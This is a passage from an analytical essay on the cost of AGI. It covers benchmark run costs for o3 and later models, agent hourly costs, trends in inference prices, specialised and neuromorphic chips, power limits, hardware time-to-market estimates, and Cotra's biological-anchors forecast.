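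OpenAI had not yet priced o3, so ARC Prize estimated what the runs cost, and it has revised the estimate twice. Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* recorded an initial cost of $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $60 per million tokens. In 2025 ARC Prize switched to the much higher price of o1-pro, another OpenAI model. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reports that this raised the estimate for the larger run from around $3,000 a puzzle to possibly $30,000. The table applies each price to the same token counts.

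| Date of estimate | Price per million tokens | 75.7% run, per puzzle | 87.5% run, per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
| March 2025 | $600 | $201 | $34,200 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

People solved the puzzles for about $5 each. By the latest estimate, o3 cost about five times as much in the smaller run and 900 times as much in the larger one.

Later models were much cheaper. The GPT-5 figure below comes from The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*, and the Gemini 3 Pro figure comes from a forum post, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). Zvi Mowshowitz reports the Gemini 3.1 Pro result, which ARC Prize verified, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

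| Model | Date | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 1,024 samples | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| o3 preview, 6 samples | December 2024 | 75.7% | $27 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 65.7% | $0.51 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 75% | $0.49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Early 2026 | 98% | $0.52 |

The price of scoring around 75 percent fell about 54-fold in eleven months. Gemini 3.1 Pro costs almost 9,000 times less than the larger o3 run, but this comparison exaggerates progress, because the larger run used about 170 times as much computation as the smaller one to gain 12 points. A person now costs about ten times as much per puzzle as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

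Progress on real work may well be slower than on ARC-AGI-1, a famous test with a fixed format that developers can train for. OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on three-quarters of the test's public training puzzles. The newest models aren't always cheaper either. According to ARC Prize, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 percent at a slightly higher cost than earlier leaders.

### Unsolved mathematics

Prices are much higher for previously unsolved problems. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, presents 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still unsolved in August 2026. The models had to write each proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Each model had one attempt per problem, limited to $300 of spending and 72 hours of work.

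Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Its two solutions cost $218 and $247 and took 15 and 16 hours, or about $15 an hour. But the whole run cost roughly $20,000, which is about $10,000 per solved problem.

Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Astra solved five problems in all, and each solution cost between $47 and $1,384. Compute for all attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. Nearly all of that money was spent on failed attempts, which nobody knew how to avoid in advance.

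Whether $44,000 is expensive depends on how long a mathematician would have needed, which is unknown. Thomas Bloom chose only problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Writing a proof in Lean also adds work that mathematicians usually skip. Epoch AI cites an 18-page proof of another Erdős problem that took 1.2 million lines of Lean.

By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. OpenAI did not work within the $300 limit, so its proofs are better evidence of what AI systems can solve than of what the solutions cost.

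### The cost of an hour's work

Affordability depends on the price of an hour's worth of human work. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures an agent's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the agent completes half the time. In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, used a METR chart of software tasks to calculate

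hourly cost = cost of the agent's attempt ÷ hours a person needs for the task

An agent that spends $26 on a two-hour task costs $13 an hour, however long the agent takes to finish it. Each agent's hourly cost is lowest at a certain level of spending, beyond which longer tasks become disproportionately expensive. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much.

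METR's software engineers cost $120 an hour. An agent that fails half the time saves less than its hourly cost suggests, because someone has to redo the failed tasks. The last column adds $60 an hour for an engineer to do this, but not the cost of finding the failures.

| Agent and task | Agent alone, per hour of human work | With an engineer redoing the failures |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, at its cheapest | $0.40 | $60.40 |
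| GPT-5, 45-minute tasks | $13 | $73 |
| o3, at its cheapest | $40 | $100 |
| GPT-5, two-hour tasks | $120 | $180 |
| o3, 90-minute tasks | $350 | $410 |
| Engineer alone | | $120 |

Agents were therefore already cheaper than engineers on short tasks and more expensive on the longest ones they could manage. If an agent fails half its tasks and a worker paid $25 an hour has to redo them, the agent saves money only if it costs less than $12.50 an hour. GPT-5 costs slightly more than that even on 45-minute tasks. Ord warns that the OpenAI prices in the chart were estimates and may be several times too high. All of these agents were more than a year old by late 2026.

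*Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested agents that answer questions about data, at list prices from October 2026. A task cost $8.46 with Astra and 5.5 cents with the Chinese model GLM. An analyst paid $25 an hour who took 20 minutes to do the task would cost about as much as Astra and more than 100 times as much as GLM. These figures don't account for differences in accuracy. Costs also depended on the software around the models. Splitting the work among several coordinated agents raised costs by a factor of 1.7 to 4.0, depending on the group of models.

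Ord concludes, on what he calls moderate evidence, that hourly costs rise as agents take on longer tasks, so practical use will increasingly lag behind the time horizons METR reports. In response to Ord's broader argument about running costs, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* says that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls rapidly, so the burden may not last. Both can be right, because a new ability may be expensive when it first appears and cheap a year or two later, while the newest abilities remain expensive. An AGI could follow the same course, in which case a very high price in its first year would not establish the claim that its cost would be ruinous.

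### Why measures of price disagree

Estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper range from a few percent to more than tenfold a year, largely because they measure different things. Suppose model A costs $10 per million tokens and uses a million tokens on a task, so the task costs $10. Six months later, A's price is the same, but two new models are available. Model B is more capable and has the same price per token, but it uses five million tokens, so the task costs $50. Model C is as capable as A and costs only $2 per million tokens, but it uses three million, so the task costs $6.

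The price of model A hasn't changed. The price per token at its level of ability has fallen by 80 percent, and the price of the finished task at that level has fallen by 40 percent. But a customer who always buys the most capable model pays five times as much as before.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measures the change in price per token in two ways. The first follows the same models from January 2025 to July 2026, and their prices fell by only about 7 percent a year. The second uses many models to estimate how price varies with ability, then tracks the price of a fixed level of ability. That price fell by about 40 percent a year, entirely because new models were more capable at similar prices. Half of this fall happened in two months of 2025, and none of it from January to July 2026.

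*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measures the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score. It multiplies the number of tokens each model used by the price per token, then compares the cheapest models at each score level. From April 2024 to November 2025, the cost fell 5- to 10-fold a year on tests of science, mathematics and programming, though the programming estimate uses only 21 data points. On the science test, it fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. Over the same period, the cost of running the most capable models rose 3- to 18-fold a year.

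In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling 13-fold a year. According to Zhu, the estimate uses whichever combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget reaches that level most cheaply.

The cost of the earlier hundred-chip system would have to fall 16-fold to reach $25 an hour. The table shows how long this would take if each trend continued.

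| What the estimate follows | Source | Annual fall | Time to fall 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per token of the same models | Zhu | 7 percent | 40 years |
| Price per token at equal ability | Zhu | 40 percent | 5.4 years |
| Cost of a fixed benchmark score | Gundlach and colleagues | 5- to 10-fold | 1.2 to 1.7 years |
| Cheapest way to a given performance | Epoch AI | 13-fold | 1.1 years |

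For AGI, the cost of finished work at a fixed level of ability matters most, so the last two rows are closest to the right measure. They are probably too optimistic for ordinary jobs, because a small model can match a larger one on a public benchmark without matching it in those jobs. Zhu tested nine of the benchmarks behind the ability estimates and found signs that models may have seen the questions from six of them in training.

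Nobody has established how fast the price of a completed task falls when quality is held constant. Zhu reported a result in August 2026 but withdrew it in November. The token counts came from a single measurement that summer, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month, so Zhu could not detect any change in how many tokens a model used. The counts also covered only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's estimate, too few to test the 13-fold figure.

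Token counts can also be a misleading guide to cost. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the costs of a coding agent that rereads its earlier work at every step. Providers store the results of processing that text and charge less to reuse them. The stored text made up 90 to 94 percent of the tokens but only 27 to 38 percent of the cost. The agent's own output made up about 3 percent of the tokens and half the cost. Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026) gives Astra's list price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

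### Chips, software and smaller models

Gundlach and colleagues also estimate where the savings came from. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so providers have little room to charge more than the hardware costs. This makes open-weight prices a better guide to technical progress than closed-model prices. To account for cheaper hardware, they use Robi Rahman's 2024 estimate for Epoch AI, in which chips of a given performance become about 30 percent cheaper each year, a 1.4-fold gain. The remaining improvement was about threefold a year. Dividing the total by both factors gives a rough figure for competition and everything else.

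| Source of the fall | Factor per year | Halvings of price per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Software, training methods and smaller models | 3 | 1.6 |
| Competition and other causes | 1.2 to 2.3 | 0.2 to 1.2 |
| Total | 5 to 10 | 2.3 to 3.3 |

Chips therefore account for at most about a fifth of the fall in prices. Dettmers expects chips to stop improving, but even without their improvement, the other factors would have cut prices 3.5- to 7-fold a year. In 2026 chips may even have slowed the fall, since H100 rents rose.

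The threefold figure from Gundlach and colleagues combines the effects of better software and smaller models. It includes distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of a model's weights for each token. Among open models, mixture-of-experts designs were the most accurate at moderate and high budgets, while ordinary designs were cheaper at the lowest accuracy levels.

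Changing the software around a model can greatly reduce the tokens and time it needs, even with the same model and chip. Astra played ARC-AGI-3 games with two harnesses, one of which preserved its reasoning. On the games it solved with both, it used 49 percent fewer tokens and ran over three times as fast with the harness that preserved its reasoning.

These gains may not all carry over to an AGI. If general ability requires a very large model, developers can't keep shrinking it. Competition can also reduce a provider's profit margin only to zero.

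### TPUs, wafer-scale chips and single-model chips

Engineers can also make digital chips cheaper to use by designing them for fewer tasks. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is the most successful example. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi et al., 2017) describes the first version, which has 65,536 multipliers in a square grid. Each multiplier passes its data to its neighbour, so the chip can read a number once and use it many times. On Google's neural networks, it was 15 to 30 times faster than the GPUs and CPUs of the time and did 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt.

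GPUs have since caught up, because Nvidia added circuits for matrix multiplication. Google's Ironwood TPU does about 4.6 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second and reads 7.4 terabytes a second from memory, while Nvidia's B200 does about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations and reads 8 terabytes. A TPU can still be cheaper for Google, which doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin. Nvidia keeps roughly three-quarters of its revenue after production costs, so competition could lower chip prices a good deal without any new physics. Google controls more AI computing power than any other company, mainly because of its TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

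The Californian company Cerebras makes a chip out of almost an entire silicon wafer, about 21 centimetres on each side. The chip has 44 gigabytes of memory next to its processors and can read it at 21,000 terabytes a second, over 6,000 times the H100's rate. In May 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 2,522 tokens a second for one user of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on Cerebras machines, compared with 1,038 on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Like NorthPole, the chip has a demonstrated advantage in speed but is limited by its memory capacity. At 4 bits per weight, a trillion-parameter model would need twelve wafers to hold its weights, plus memory for users' conversations.

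The Canadian start-up Taalas builds a single model's weights into the circuits of a chip. In February 2026 it presented a chip for Llama 3.1 8B and reported 17,000 tokens a second for one user. It claims the system costs 20 times less to build than comparable hardware and uses a tenth of the power. The chip compresses some weights to 3 bits, which makes the model less accurate.

A larger problem is that the chip's weights can't be changed. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, 19 months before the chip appeared. If the cost of reaching a given score keeps falling five- to tenfold a year, newer models on ordinary chips would cancel a 20-fold advantage in 1.3 to 1.9 years. Single-model chips make more sense for jobs that an existing model does well enough.

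Cerebras and Taalas both place memory beside processing, which is also the main idea behind NorthPole. Their chips are still digital accelerators, so this part of neuromorphic design can reduce costs without spikes or analog circuits.

### How power limits the volume of work

Electricity is a small part of the hourly cost, but it limits how many AI systems can run, because new power plants and grid connections can take years. The table assumes a site with one gigawatt of power and H100s that draw 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling. The systems run at human speed around the clock, while a full-time employee works 2,000 hours a year.

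| FLOP/s per system | Systems on one gigawatt | Full-time workers they could match |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 714,000 | 3.1 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 7,140 | 31,000 |
| 10¹⁹ | 71 | 310 |
| 10²¹ | Less than one | 3, with 1.4 gigawatts for a single system |

Epoch AI reported in March 2026 that the world's AI chips could together read 70 million terabytes a second from memory, equal to 21 million H100s. If a human-level AI worker needed one H100, those chips could do the work of about 92 million full-time employees. If each worker needed a hundred, they could do the work of 920,000. In October Epoch AI wrote that the compute build-out could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. That is plausible if each agent needs about one chip, but not if each needs a hundred.

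Total memory bandwidth has been growing 4.1-fold a year, and power supply can't keep up with that for long. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 21 million H100s would draw about 29 gigawatts. Ho and colleagues found that efficiency doubles every 2.7 years. If that continues, the power needed would still grow about 3.2-fold a year and reach nearly 300 gigawatts after two years, well over half of average US electricity output.

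Energy-efficient hardware can be worth more than the electricity it saves. Halving the power use of a hundred-chip system saves about $5 an hour on electricity. If the site has no power to spare, it also frees enough to run a second such system, whose work could sell for hundreds of dollars an hour.

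## How long new hardware has taken to reach the market

Data centres with no spare power have good reason to buy more efficient hardware, but nobody yet sells an unconventional chip that can run a leading AI model. If AGI needed such a chip, the arrival of AGI would depend on how fast engineers could turn a prototype into a mass-produced product. Past projects have taken from just over a year to 40 years to do this. In most of the slow ones, factories had to learn to make something new.

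### From prototype to mass production

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list six improvements in how manufacturers make transistors:

| Improvement | What it does | Start | Mass production | Years, about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strained silicon | Stretches the crystal so that current flows faster | 1991–92 | 2003 | 12 |
| Immersion lithography | Prints finer circuits by shining light through water | 1989 | 2007 | 18 |
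| Tri-gate transistor | Wraps the gate around three sides of the channel | 1987 | 2011 | 24 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | Prints finer circuits with light of very short wavelength | Early 1990s | 2020 | 25 |
| Gate-all-around transistor | Surrounds the channel with the gate | 1988 | 2022 | 34 |
| Hafnium oxide insulator | Reduces leakage through the gate | 1967 | 2007 | 40 |

They call the examples "not cherry-picked", but according to a footnote, one of them picked the first six from the past 20 years that came to mind. All six succeeded, so the list doesn't show how many prototypes never reached the market.

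The median time to market is about 24 years, but it depends on when the count begins. The count for extreme-ultraviolet lithography starts at the first serious investment, but the Dutch manufacturer ASML built its first prototype machine in 2006, only 14 years before mass production. A Berkeley group built a close relative of the tri-gate transistor in 1998, 13 years before the tri-gate transistor reached the market. Counting from those two dates instead lowers the median to 16 years. However, the first-prototype dates come from quick literature searches, so some prototypes may be older than the table suggests.

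The delay was also partly because chipmakers had little reason to adopt hafnium oxide while the ordinary insulator still worked. They switched when that insulator had become so thin that it leaked badly. If AGI depended on a new device, chipmakers would have much more reason to hurry.

Even so, the industry usually needs about 20 years to get from a demonstration to manufacturing, according to Sri Samavedam of Imec, a Belgian chip research centre, whom Allyn-Feuer and Sanders quote. Their one fast example is a new type of magnetic head for disk drives, which took about five years. In that case manufacturers mainly had to replace one thin layer of material with another.

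### Graphics chips, the TPU and Etched

New uses for existing kinds of chip have arrived much faster. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes how GPUs, designed for video games and animation, came to train neural networks. Researchers were experimenting with this by 2004, and by 2012 GPUs had made much deeper networks practical. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two cores and four GPUs. The change took about eight years and needed no new factory, because gamers had already paid for developing the chips.

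Google's first TPU took 15 months from design to use in data centres, according to Jouppi and colleagues. Google had considered special chips since 2006 but had enough spare computers to run the few programs that would have benefited. The project became urgent in 2013, when Google calculated that it would have to double its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day.

The engineers saved time by keeping the chip simple. They used an established 28-nanometre process, put the chip on a card that fitted into existing servers, and made it work with Google's existing AI software. They also left out support for sparse networks, which many neuromorphic chips depend on. Google was its own customer, so it didn't have to persuade anyone to buy an untested product.

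The 15 months do not include the time spent developing the underlying idea. Jouppi and colleagues cite work from 1980 on the grid design that the chip uses. Counted from 1980, the TPU took 35 years, as long as the gate-all-around transistor. A fair comparison between the fast and slow cases has to count from the same stage of development.

A more recent digital example is Etched, a Californian company that makes chips for running AI models. SVDaily's *Etched Emerges From Stealth With $800 Million Funding* (2026) reports the company's claim that it had a working chip less than three years after its first major funding. In July 2026, Etched was still testing its first full product with customers.

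### Which cases resemble neuromorphic and analog chips

*Brain-inspired computing* (Mehonic and Kenyon, 2021) divides neuromorphic chips into digital designs and designs with some analog circuitry. For manufacturing, it matters more whether a chip needs new materials, because an ordinary factory can make analog circuits from ordinary transistors.

The table matches each kind of chip with its closest precedent. The dates are rough guesses for the chip alone and assume a serious effort began in late 2026 with a working prototype.

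| Kind of chip | Example | Closest precedent | Chip in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital neuromorphic | NorthPole, Loihi 2 | TPU, Etched | 2028–2030 |
| Analog or random circuits made of ordinary transistors | Extropic's chips | TPU, with more time for testing | 2028–2031 |
| Memory devices with added materials | IBM's speech chips | Disk heads, strained silicon | 2031–2038 |
| New kinds of device | Cambridge memristor | The six transistor improvements | 2038–2066 |

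Hooker cites lead times of 10 to 20 years for hardware based on new materials, which would put the last row towards the early end of its range.

IBM presented its digital neuromorphic chip, TrueNorth, in 2014, and Intel presented the first Loihi in 2017. Ordinary factories made both chips, but neither became a mass-market product. Few commercial tasks suit neuromorphic chips, and they are still hard to program.

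### The 0.3 percent estimate

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate how likely it is that a superior alternative to the transistor will be carrying AGI by 2043. They multiply three probabilities:

- a 20 percent chance that by about 2035 someone invents a device that factories can mass-produce and that beats the transistor on both cost and energy per operation
- a 5 percent chance that such a device is more than ten times better
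- a 30 percent chance that industry can then scale it up within 5 to 15 years

0.20 × 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.003, or 0.3 percent

The 20 percent is an informed judgement, since Sanders wrote a doctoral thesis on possible successors to the transistor. He favours the tunnel transistor, which can switch on a smaller voltage change than the limit of 60 millivolts per decade allows for ordinary transistors, and which is made by much the same process. The estimate covers only replacements for the transistor, so it doesn't apply to digital neuromorphic chips, which arrange ordinary transistors in a new way.

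The 5 percent depends on the tenfold threshold, which they consider the smallest gain that could quickly overcome silicon's advantages. Google also aimed for a tenfold gain in performance per dollar when it designed the TPU. A smaller gain might be enough at a site with no spare power, but even a tenfold gain may be too small for AGI. It would cut the hundred-chip system from $392 to $39 an hour, close to the $25 line, while a system that needs 10²¹ FLOP/s would still cost $392,000 an hour.

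The 30 percent looks too high for a new device. If someone invented it in 2035, industry would have eight years to bring it to market, but the fastest of the six improvements took about 12. The figure looks too low for a chip that ordinary factories can already make.

The table shows how the result changes. Only the first row is an estimate by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, and the others are illustrations.

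| Case | Better device | Tenfold gain | Scaled in time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 20% | 5% | 30% | 0.3% |
| New device, as slow as past ones | 20% | 5% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Every factor doubled | 40% | 10% | 60% | 2.4% |
| Chip that ordinary factories can make | 50% | 20% | 60% | 6% |

The exact figure of 0.3 percent is therefore unreliable, but getting a large probability requires optimism about all three factors. The estimate also concerns whether new hardware will arrive, not whether AGI needs it. If digital AGI worked but cost far too much, investors would put much more money into alternatives, and all three probabilities would rise.

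### Whether AI could shorten the wait

One reply to the estimate is that AI may speed up chip design. Unconventional AI, an American start-up that wants to make AI chips 1,000 times more energy-efficient, provides some early evidence. Nellis reports in *Unconventional AI buys Israeli chip startup NeuReality to speed product development* that the company had expected to spend three years on research and five developing a product. Its chief executive, Naveen Rao, said that by October 2026 AI tools had helped it finish one test chip and nearly complete a second. However, a test chip is still far from a product, and Rao has an interest in reporting fast progress.

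Other companies sell such tools. Normal Computing (2026) claims its software brings custom chips to market twice as fast. Vinci uses AI to simulate heat and other physics in chip designs, according to Dina (2026) in *Chip simulation startup Vinci raises $250m at a $1.5bn valuation*.

How much time AI saves depends on how much of the work is design. Suppose a chip takes 24 months to design and 12 to manufacture and test. If AI doubles the speed of design, the total falls from 36 months to 24. If AI made design instant, the project would still take 12 months. AI would save less time in developing a new material, because engineers spend most of that time running experiments in the factory. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that early AGIs would face the same slow process as human engineers. Accurate simulation could replace some of those experiments, but a manufacturer would still have to make and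 test the chips.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker uses the term *hardware lottery* for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time were bad at the large matrix multiplications that neural networks need. Some engineers built special machines, including an analog neural network chip in 1991. These soon disappeared, because every redesign was expensive and there were no consumer sales to cover the cost. Ordinary processors were also improving so fast that they could quickly overtake a specialised one. Neural networks became practical only when researchers could run them on GPUs.

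Methods that suit GPUs now have an advantage. Capsule networks, a proposed design for image recognition, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and TPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that developers may keep improving transformers because transformers suit the hardware, and neglect alternatives such as text diffusion. Text diffusion models seem to tolerate the noise of analog chips better than transformers do.

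Makers of unconventional hardware face the same pressure. In September 2026 Extropic introduced transformer-like models for its random-circuit chip, although it expects such chips to lead eventually to entirely new kinds of model. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) explains that transformers account for an enormous share of AI chips' work.

The success of GPUs is weak evidence that they are the best hardware for AI. Developers chose today's models partly because they run well on GPUs, so comparing chips by how well they run those models favours GPUs. A fair test would run each kind of hardware with the methods that suit it best, but nobody has yet found those methods for most unconventional hardware.

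However, the lottery doesn't show that a better combination exists. In 2020 Hooker compared trying to reach human-level intelligence by enlarging neural networks to building a ladder to the moon. Models have improved greatly since then on the same general kind of chip. AGI could also be affordable on GPUs even if something better is possible.

### Why the first machines are expensive

The first reason is fixed cost. Hooker writes that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop. If a company spends $50 million on the design and sells 1,000 chips, it has to recover $50,000 per chip, compared with $50 if it sells a million. A new factory costs far more, an estimated $7 billion in 2017.

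New processes also produce many faulty chips. Suppose a silicon wafer costs $10,000 to process and holds 50 large chips. If five of them work, each working chip costs $2,000, but if 40 work, each costs $250.

Missing software makes the useful work more expensive still, because programmers can't keep the chip busy.

These costs fall as companies make more machines and learn from their mistakes. A learning curve describes this by assuming that each doubling of total output cuts the cost by a fixed percentage. If the cut is 20 percent:

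cost after n doublings = first cost × 0.8ⁿ

After ten doublings, the cost is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, of the initial cost. The last column of the table applies this to a system that does the same work as the hundred H100s but starts at ten times their hourly cost.

| Doublings | Total output, compared with the first batch | Cost, compared with the first | Cost of the system per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
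| 0 | 1 | 100% | $3,920 |
| 1 | 2 | 80% | $3,136 |
| 5 | 32 | 33% | $1,285 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11% | $421 |
| 23 | 8.4 million | 0.6% | $23 |

Ten doublings would only bring the new system close to the present cost of the GPUs, which would have become cheaper by then. To get below $25 an hour through learning alone, manufacturers would have to make over eight million times the first batch. New hardware therefore needs a large physical advantage as well.

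Someone also has to buy the expensive early machines. Suppose the first 1,000 cost $1 million each, while a conventional machine that does the same work costs $107,000. If each later batch sells at the unit cost reached by the end of that batch, buyers would pay about $36 billion more over the ten doublings than they would for conventional machines. Silicon chips never faced this problem, because early transistors had no better rival and sales of each generation helped pay for the next. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that new hardware now has to rely on investors for this stage.

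They think a challenger would do better to start in a side market, as energy-saving ARM processors did in phones before they competed in laptops. For neuromorphic chips, that market could be drones and small robots.

### Investment and failures in 2025 and 2026

In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered the lack of investment the clearest evidence that no alternative to the transistor was close. Some investment has since come. Rao and three co-founders started Unconventional AI in September 2025 (최, 2026, *80년 컴퓨팅의 규칙을 깨다…AI 컴퓨팅의 근본을 재설계하는 ‘언컨벤셔널 AI’*). Three months later, before it had a chip, the company raised $475 million at a valuation of $4.5 billion. Nellis reports that in October 2026 it agreed to buy NeuReality, an Israeli chip company, for its experience in finishing products.

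Its 1,000-fold target will be harder to meet than it sounds, because conventional chips keep improving. If their efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, they will be 3.6 times more efficient after five years, and a chip 1,000 times more efficient than those of 2025 would then be only about 280 times more efficient than conventional ones. That would still be a large advantage, but no unconventional chip has come near it on a complete AI task.

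Extropic (2026) announced in July that the US Department of Commerce planned to give the company up to $75 million to help it build its first large systems and have a later chip made in an American factory. The agreement is non-binding, and the money depends on further negotiations and technical milestones. Extropic has already tested prototypes from two factories, which supports its claim that the design doesn't depend on a special process.

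Rain AI shows how little a letter of intent may be worth. Data Center Dynamics reported that OpenAI signed one in 2019 to spend $51 million on the start-up's neuromorphic chips once they were available. In 2023 Rain was telling investors that the first chips might ship the following October. By May 2025 a planned $150 million funding round had collapsed, and the company was looking for a $3 million loan and a buyer, according to AIM Research's *Rain AI’s Neuromorphic Vision Hits Financial Hurdles*. OpenAI later acquired some of Rain's patents after an attempted sale of the company failed, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI Acquired Patents from Altman-Backed AI Chip Startup Following Failed Acquisition*. One failed company is weak evidence about the technology, but its history resembles that of the neural network chips of the 1990s.

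Public money is also going into the field. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British body that funds risky research, started a programme on cheaper AI computing in March 2024. The goal is to cut the hardware cost of training large AI models more than 1,000-fold. The programme had an original budget of £42 million (PublicTechnology, *Government R&D unit unveils £42m project to ‘redefine’ computing*, 2024) and now has nearly £100 million in backing (ARIA, *Scaling Compute*).

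ARIA is also setting up a £50 million laboratory to test hardware for running trained AI models. Each test system will contain one unproven technology, such as a new processor or memory. ARIA plans to let real users run models on each system and to compare the whole system with commercial ones. Few published measurements include that comparison.

Meeting ARIA's target could lower costs much more than meeting Unconventional AI's, which would save only the $10 an hour of electricity for the hundred-chip system. If hardware for running models also became 1,000 times cheaper, the system's other costs would fall from $382 an hour to 38 cents.

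## How forecasts handle doubt about the hardware

A forecast of when AGI becomes affordable has to allow for the chance that ordinary chips are the wrong machine for it. Forecasters can express that doubt in three ways:

- They can widen the range for the computation an AGI needs, so that the forecast averages over cheap machines and hopelessly expensive ones.
- They can add a separate branch in which conventional chips never become good enough, and the date depends on when new hardware arrives.
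- They can put a price penalty on early systems, which then run on conventional chips but cost many times a human wage for some years.

A forecast can represent the claim that digital AGI would be ruinously expensive by using a wide range of computing requirements, with an upper end that nobody could afford. The claim that digital AGI is impossible needs a separate branch, because every value in the range is an amount of digital computation that would work. A price penalty suits the view that digital AGI will be expensive only at first. The claim that unconventional hardware would save money but isn't required needs none of these adjustments, since a cheaper option can only bring the date forward.

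### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known forecast, Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), relies almost entirely on a range. It tries to estimate when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that the framework treats computation as the main bottleneck. According to Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI the biological anchors method in a nutshell*, the method estimates what it would cost to train a model as big as a human brain on the hardest tasks people do, and when somebody will be able to afford it.

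Cotra multiplies three quantities:

training operations = operations per second of thought × seconds of thought per example × number of examples

Her range for the model's operations per second is centred on 10¹⁶, ten times her central estimate for the brain, to allow for the cruder designs of 2020. She also had to estimate the number of parameters, because larger models need more training examples. Typical networks do 1 to 100 operations per parameter for each input, and she estimated that a model working at human speed would process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second, roughly the pace at which people speak, read and react. She settled on one parameter for every 30 operations a second, or about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

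Her largest uncertainty was the length of an example, meaning how long the model has to work before it can tell whether it did well. She considered everything from one second to several years plausible. Her median for training therefore runs from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations. With examples of one second, the lower figure implies about 10¹⁵ of them:

10¹⁶ × 1 × 10¹⁵ = 10³¹

With the same number of examples, each would have to last 10⁷ seconds, or about four months, to reach 10³⁸.

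This forecast is about training and uses running cost only as an input. At the 2026 rent of $3.92 an hour for an H100, a model that needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s costs $39 an hour to run, which is close to the $25 line. Training it with 10³¹ operations would cost about $11 trillion. If computation became a hundred times cheaper, training would still cost $110 billion, while running would cost 39 cents an hour. So on her central figures, anyone who could afford to train the model could easily afford to run it. Her dates are therefore of little use to a reader who suspects that running cost is the real obstacle.

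Cotra included new hardware in her forecast of chip prices. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a group that studies forecasting, quotes the relevant passages. Cotra expected a one-time sixfold gain from chips designed for deep learning. She thought computation per dollar would eventually go well beyond the plateau she foresaw for silicon, possibly by several orders of magnitude. She considered optical computing the nearest candidate, with reversible and quantum computing further away. In her model, unconventional hardware can make AGI cheaper but is never required. She warned that, of all her numbers, she most expected the hardware prices to be wrong, because she had not interviewed any hardware experts about them.

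She also reserved a 10 percent probability that all her estimates of the required computation are far too low. That 10 percent would include the possibility that AGI needs new hardware, along with any other reason the estimates might be far too low.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Cotra's report gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. In August 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later review, credits her with foreseeing the AI boom but finds a date in the 2050s no longer plausible.

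Cotra's dates are very sensitive to the economic inputs. In 2022 FRI asked 169 people, 80 of them forecasters with strong records and the rest experts, about future chip prices, spending on AI and gains in training efficiency. Hadshar put the 80 forecasters' median answers into Cotra's model. The result was a 35 percent chance that enough computation would be available by 2070, compared with Cotra's 46 percent by 2050. Some of the forecasters' answers had already turned out wrong by 2023, although they were given two years after Cotra's. The price question covered any "widely-used processor", so a forecaster who expected optical chips to take over could account for them, but only by predicting a lower price.

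### The 16 percent estimate

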